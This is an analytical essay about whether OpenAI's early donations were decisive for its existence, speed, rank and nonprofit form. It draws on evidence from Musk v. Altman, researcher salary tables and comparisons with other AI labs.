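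That lab would also have depended on gifts, but Altman's plan shows how little money the founders needed to start. Ten researchers at $275,000 each, the salary OpenAI soon paid its founding team, would have cost $2.75 million a year. In February 2016, Altman agreed to give $10 million a year for three years, alongside $20 million a year from Musk and $5 million from other donors, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

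OpenAI said in its counterclaims that Musk wanted a larger role only if the lab was independent of Y Combinator. By then, the other founders had already made offers to their first researchers. If they had refused his condition and lost his money, the other $15 million a year would have covered OpenAI's actual spending in 2016 but only about half of it in 2017. This estimate is optimistic because Altman ended up giving only $3.75 million.

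In an email on 20 November, Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) He thought that paying staff partly in Y Combinator shares and partly with a salary from a charity would confuse their incentives. OpenAI quoted this email against him in the lawsuit. But in another email that month, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity. He also mentioned a great call with Brockman, which probably took place on 22 November, so he appears to have changed his mind within days.

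If OpenAI had started as a company, it could probably have raised the money from investors. It spent about $40 million in its first two full years, less than Khosla Ventures alone later invested in it. Most of the people OpenAI named as donors at its launch also invested in startups, and two of them, Musk and Thiel, had backed DeepMind. As a company, OpenAI would have given its researchers shares in the lab itself, and its investors would probably have wanted board seats and eventually a product.

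OpenAI might have paid more for computing if it had been a for-profit company. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, specifically for its "nonprofit research". Cloud providers give discounts to promising startups too, though perhaps not such large ones. By 2018 OpenAI was renting a lot of computing from Google, so Microsoft's discount may not have mattered much.

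By December 2016 Musk was having doubts about the charity again. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been "the wrong move" because people there felt less urgency.

### A for-profit in 2017, or Tesla

In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, suggested that an initial $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. Even $200 million is 50% more than OpenAI received in gifts from 2016 to 2021.

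Musk expected to dominate the first investment round. A draft ownership table gave 51.2% of the company to him and 11% each to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. His wealth manager registered the company on 15 September, so the money could have arrived by the end of the year if the other founders hadn't refused to give Musk control.

OpenAI's leaders had other ways to raise money, but these would have taken longer. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens, then dropped the idea. In March Zilis reported that four or five large corporations were interested in investing, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. A month later Altman hoped to begin a first funding round within four to six weeks, mostly with Hoffman's money. OpenAI didn't announce its capped-profit company until March 2019.

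If gifts had stopped in autumn 2017, OpenAI would probably have had to survive at least six months before investors replaced the money. It might have closed a deal faster under pressure, but on worse terms. The corporations had also seen research that donors paid for, including the Dota victory, so their interest in 2018 doesn't prove they would have invested in 2015.

Musk's proposal to move OpenAI into Tesla promised the most money. OpenAI said the lab would have had a budget of $1 billion "right away", about 19 times what it spent in 2018. That figure comes from Musk's opponents, and the plan he endorsed in writing was slower. It came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla. Karpathy suggested that OpenAI first help Tesla finish a self-driving system, which he expected to take two or three years. Tesla would then use the money from selling more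 cars to pay for AI research on Google's scale.

OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla, so the merger might have driven away many of the people it was meant to fund. Musk pursued advanced AI at Tesla without them. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell that Tesla had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. But in 2023 he started xAI as a separate company. Tesla's experience suggests that a large budget wasn't enough without a team that wanted to build general-purpose AI.

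### What researchers gave up to join a charity

OpenAI asked its first researchers to accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. Most of the figures below come from a February 2016 email from Brockman to Musk, and the figure for Sutskever comes from WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

| Researcher | Alternative | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Offer from Google | $6 million |
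| Wojciech Zaremba | Verbal offer from Facebook | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Existing job at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | Existing job at Google | $765,000, including $600,000 in shares |
| John Schulman | Offer from DeepMind | $250,000 |

OpenAI initially offered each member of its founding team $175,000. Altman heard on the day of the launch that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. Each member of the founding team also got 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. By Brockman's valuation method, that was worth about $260,000 at the time, and about $1.6 million once people could sell it eight years later.

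The amount of pay they gave up therefore varied a lot. Schulman earned more than DeepMind had offered him, at least after the raise, though he thought he could easily have negotiated that offer up to $300,000. Zaremba gave up more than half of Facebook's offer, even counting the whole stock award as one year's pay. Sutskever received $1.9 million in 2016, less than a third of what Google had offered.

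These pay cuts were themselves a large contribution. If 20 researchers gave up an average of $300,000 a year and Sutskever gave up another $4 million, the cuts were worth $10 million a year, compared with the $13.8 million donors gave in 2016. The $300,000 average is a guess, but the total shows how valuable the founders' ability to attract people was.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits much of OpenAI's ability to recruit researchers to its non-profit status. It reports that Brockman approached ten leading researchers and nine accepted, for a fraction of what they could have earned at Google or Microsoft. It also says that part of the appeal was OpenAI's charter, which promised to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. But OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, more than two years after those nine had joined, so it can't have influenced them.

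The founders expected the charity's purpose to help with hiring. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and in his draft he said that the pay was low but "the goal and the structure are right". Altman reported that recruits were joking about DeepMind's offers, which "unfortunately" didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* reports that Musk described an open-source non-profit as the opposite of Google.

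Openness also attracted researchers. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing all of OpenAI's research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", even though it would make sense to share less later. But a company could also have offered researchers the freedom to publish, as Facebook's lab already did.

### Could a company have hired the same team?

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a non-profit. According to notes that OpenAI published, Musk had said four months earlier, in a call about turning OpenAI into a company, that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He evidently believed then that a company with a public mission could keep it.

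Later events mostly support him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees moved to the capped-profit company in 2019, and the researchers who founded Anthropic out of concern about safety chose to start a company rather than another charity. OpenAI's charitable status hadn't kept Karpathy from leaving for Tesla in 2017. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that attracting top talent was one of the reasons OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit.

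However, the people who stayed when OpenAI went from a charity to a company might not have joined a company in 2015. By 2019 they had colleagues and projects they didn't want to leave, and the new company offered them a share of its profits. A company founded in 2015 would have resembled DeepMind but had less money. As a charity, OpenAI gave researchers a clear reason to choose it over Google, and Brockman wanted it to enter the field as "a neutral group".

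A company with the same founders, a written public mission and a promise to publish could probably have hired most of the team. It could also have offered shares, which mattered to people like Tulloch, who hesitated over the pay cut. It might have lost a few people who distrusted the profit motive. If Sutskever had been one of them, the loss could have changed OpenAI's history. He and Brockman preferred a for-profit company by late 2017, but he might not have accepted one two years earlier. His stake in OpenAI's company is now worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED, but he couldn't have expected that when he turned down Google.

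### Existence, speed, rank and legal form

The argument that OpenAI would not have existed without the gifts rests on how hopeless the project looked in 2015. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed too far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Investors would have had the same worry, and they need a chance of making money, but a donor can support a project that will probably fail if success would matter enough.

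DeepMind found investors in 2011, though its backers were much less famous than OpenAI's. OpenAI's founders needed only a few million dollars to open and about $40 million to get through 2017. There was perhaps an 80% chance that they would have started a similar lab without gifts. The chance that it would have become as important as OpenAI is lower, because that depended on hiring the same people and making many of the same research choices.

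Starting as a company could have made OpenAI grow faster or slower. A company would probably have spent its first months negotiating with investors, while OpenAI could begin hiring once donors had promised money. But by 2018, a company that had raised $200 million would have had four times as much new money as OpenAI received in gifts that year.

It isn't clear how much faster OpenAI could have moved with that money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase its number of GPUs more than eightfold as soon as possible. But in November Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Brockman may have been trying to reassure himself during the argument with Musk, or OpenAI may have temporarily lacked the staff to use more computers. The gifts could plausibly have brought its early work forward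 by several months, and reliance on gifts could then have delayed its larger experiments by up to a year.

Gifts alone didn't make OpenAI a leading lab. In December 2018, after donors had given it $97 million, Musk put its chance of being relevant to Google at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He underestimated OpenAI, but Microsoft did provide the resources seven months later. The gifts helped OpenAI become a leading lab mainly by paying for the team and early results that made it worth investing in. They were decisive only if a lab founded as a company would have built a weaker team or run out of time, which is possible but hard to show.

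It is much easier to judge whether OpenAI's legal form depended on gifts. OpenAI could not have operated as a charity for three years without them, and its donors cared that it was one. Zilis told Musk in September 2017 that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's first grant. The account is third-hand and Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy was willing to give money partly to keep OpenAI a charity.

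Without gifts, the OpenAI Foundation would probably not own a quarter of the company or appoint its directors. A parallel charity like the one Musk suggested might have received some shares, but investors who had funded the lab from the start would have had little reason to give the charity control.

### Labs with and without gifts

Other labs' histories offer a rough check on these judgements.

| Lab | Started | Early funding | Reached or came near the frontier? |
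|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Investors, then Google from 2014 | Yes |
| Allen Institute for AI | 2014 | Gifts from Paul Allen, including $125 million | Briefly, in language research |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $133.2 million in gifts by 2021, then mainly investors | Yes |
| EleutherAI | 2020, a non-profit from 2023 | Grants and company support, with a budget under $3 million a year | No |
| xAI | 2023 | Nearly $135 million from investors by December 2023 | Yes |
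| Mistral | 2023 | €105 million from investors in its first round | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Yes |

xAI, Mistral (a French company) and DeepSeek (a Chinese one) show that a new lab no longer needs gifts. They are poor evidence about 2015, because all three started after ChatGPT had shown investors that large language models could attract millions of users. OpenAI and others had also published many of the methods by then, and there were far more people who knew how to train large models. Mistral's founders, for example, had worked at DeepMind and Meta. If OpenAI's early gifts helped to create these conditions, then the newer labs benefited from gifts they never received.

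DeepMind is a better test because it reached the frontier before OpenAI existed. Private money could start a leading AI lab even in 2011, when investors had less reason to believe in the idea. But DeepMind is only one success, and Google took over its funding within three years. Vicarious also relied on investors but never became a frontier lab.

The Allen Institute is the closest match for OpenAI as a charity. It opened a year earlier, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its mission as similar and its funding as comparable. It also had an early lead in language models. In February 2018, four months before GPT-1, its researchers and colleagues at the University of Washington published ELMo, a model that beat the best previous results on several language tests. OpenAI and Google then built much larger models, while the institute put more of its effort into scientific and environmental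 tools.

The institute's history shows that $125 million in gifts was not enough to produce a frontier lab. More money might not have produced one either, because the institute's leaders chose different goals. Ted Schmitt, who runs its conservation work, told the Chronicle that the institute looks for gaps that fast-moving companies won't fill.

EleutherAI's small size was also partly a choice. Biderman turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times its annual budget, if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2018 and created a company. The difference in their sizes therefore reflects their willingness to take investment as well as the gifts they received.

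DeepSeek reported that training one of its models cost about $6 million, a sum the Allen Institute could have afforded. That figure covers only the final training run, not the chips, salaries and failed experiments that came before it. Even so, it suggests that grant-funded groups lacked more than the money for one large run. They would also have needed a large team working for years to build such a model.

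### AI progress without OpenAI

OpenAI's founders thought that powerful AI would probably arrive without them. In his first email to Musk about the lab, Altman wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This belief also gave them a convenient reason to join the race, so it isn't independent evidence that they were right. But Google did have large advantages. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017, when Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000.

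Google was also working on language models throughout this period.

| Date | Google, including DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The transformer, the design behind almost all later language models | |
| June 2018 | | GPT-1 |
| October 2018 | BERT, soon used in Google Search | |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | Meena, an experimental chatbot | |
| June 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| May 2021 | LaMDA, a more capable chatbot | |
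| April 2022 | PaLM, about three times the size of GPT-3 | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |

Google could have offered the public a capable chatbot before ChatGPT. Its LaMDA model was convincing enough that a Google engineer publicly claimed in June 2022 that it was sentient. Google held LaMDA back from general release, partly because chatbots give false and offensive answers, and a famous search company had more to lose from them than a lesser-known company. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

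Another company might have pushed Google to release a chatbot. Two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbots left in 2021 to found Character.AI, an investor-funded company that released a public chatbot in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Character.AI focused on entertainment and might not have had the same effect as OpenAI, but its release shows that OpenAI wasn't the only group ready to offer such a product.

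OpenAI's models influenced Google's later ones, which weakens this argument. The BERT paper compared its results directly with GPT-1's. GPT-3 gave every lab a reason to build larger models, and a former OpenAI researcher, Geoffrey Irving, helped persuade DeepMind to do so. Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the transformer and the computers, but its leaders might have taken longer to decide that much larger language models were worth the cost.

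Without OpenAI, it seems most likely that the first very popular chatbot would have arrived one to two years later, though anything from a few months to four years is plausible. This is a guess based on the dates above, and the founders' own forecasts show how wrong such guesses can be. In the same July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted convincing chatbots within three years, which was roughly right, and that AI would completely solve robotics by then, which was badly wrong. The effect of the gifts is smaller than the effect of OpenAI's existence, because a similar lab might have been founded without them. If there was an 80% chance of such a lab, and it would have had the same effect as OpenAI, an 18-month delay without OpenAI implies an expected delay of less than four months without the gifts.

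OpenAI's absence might have affected who led the field more than how quickly it advanced. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company, and Musk set up xAI to compete with OpenAI. Some of the people involved in OpenAI would probably have founded other labs, but others might have stayed at Google, where Sutskever was working in 2015. Google would then have had fewer serious rivals and less reason to release its chatbots.
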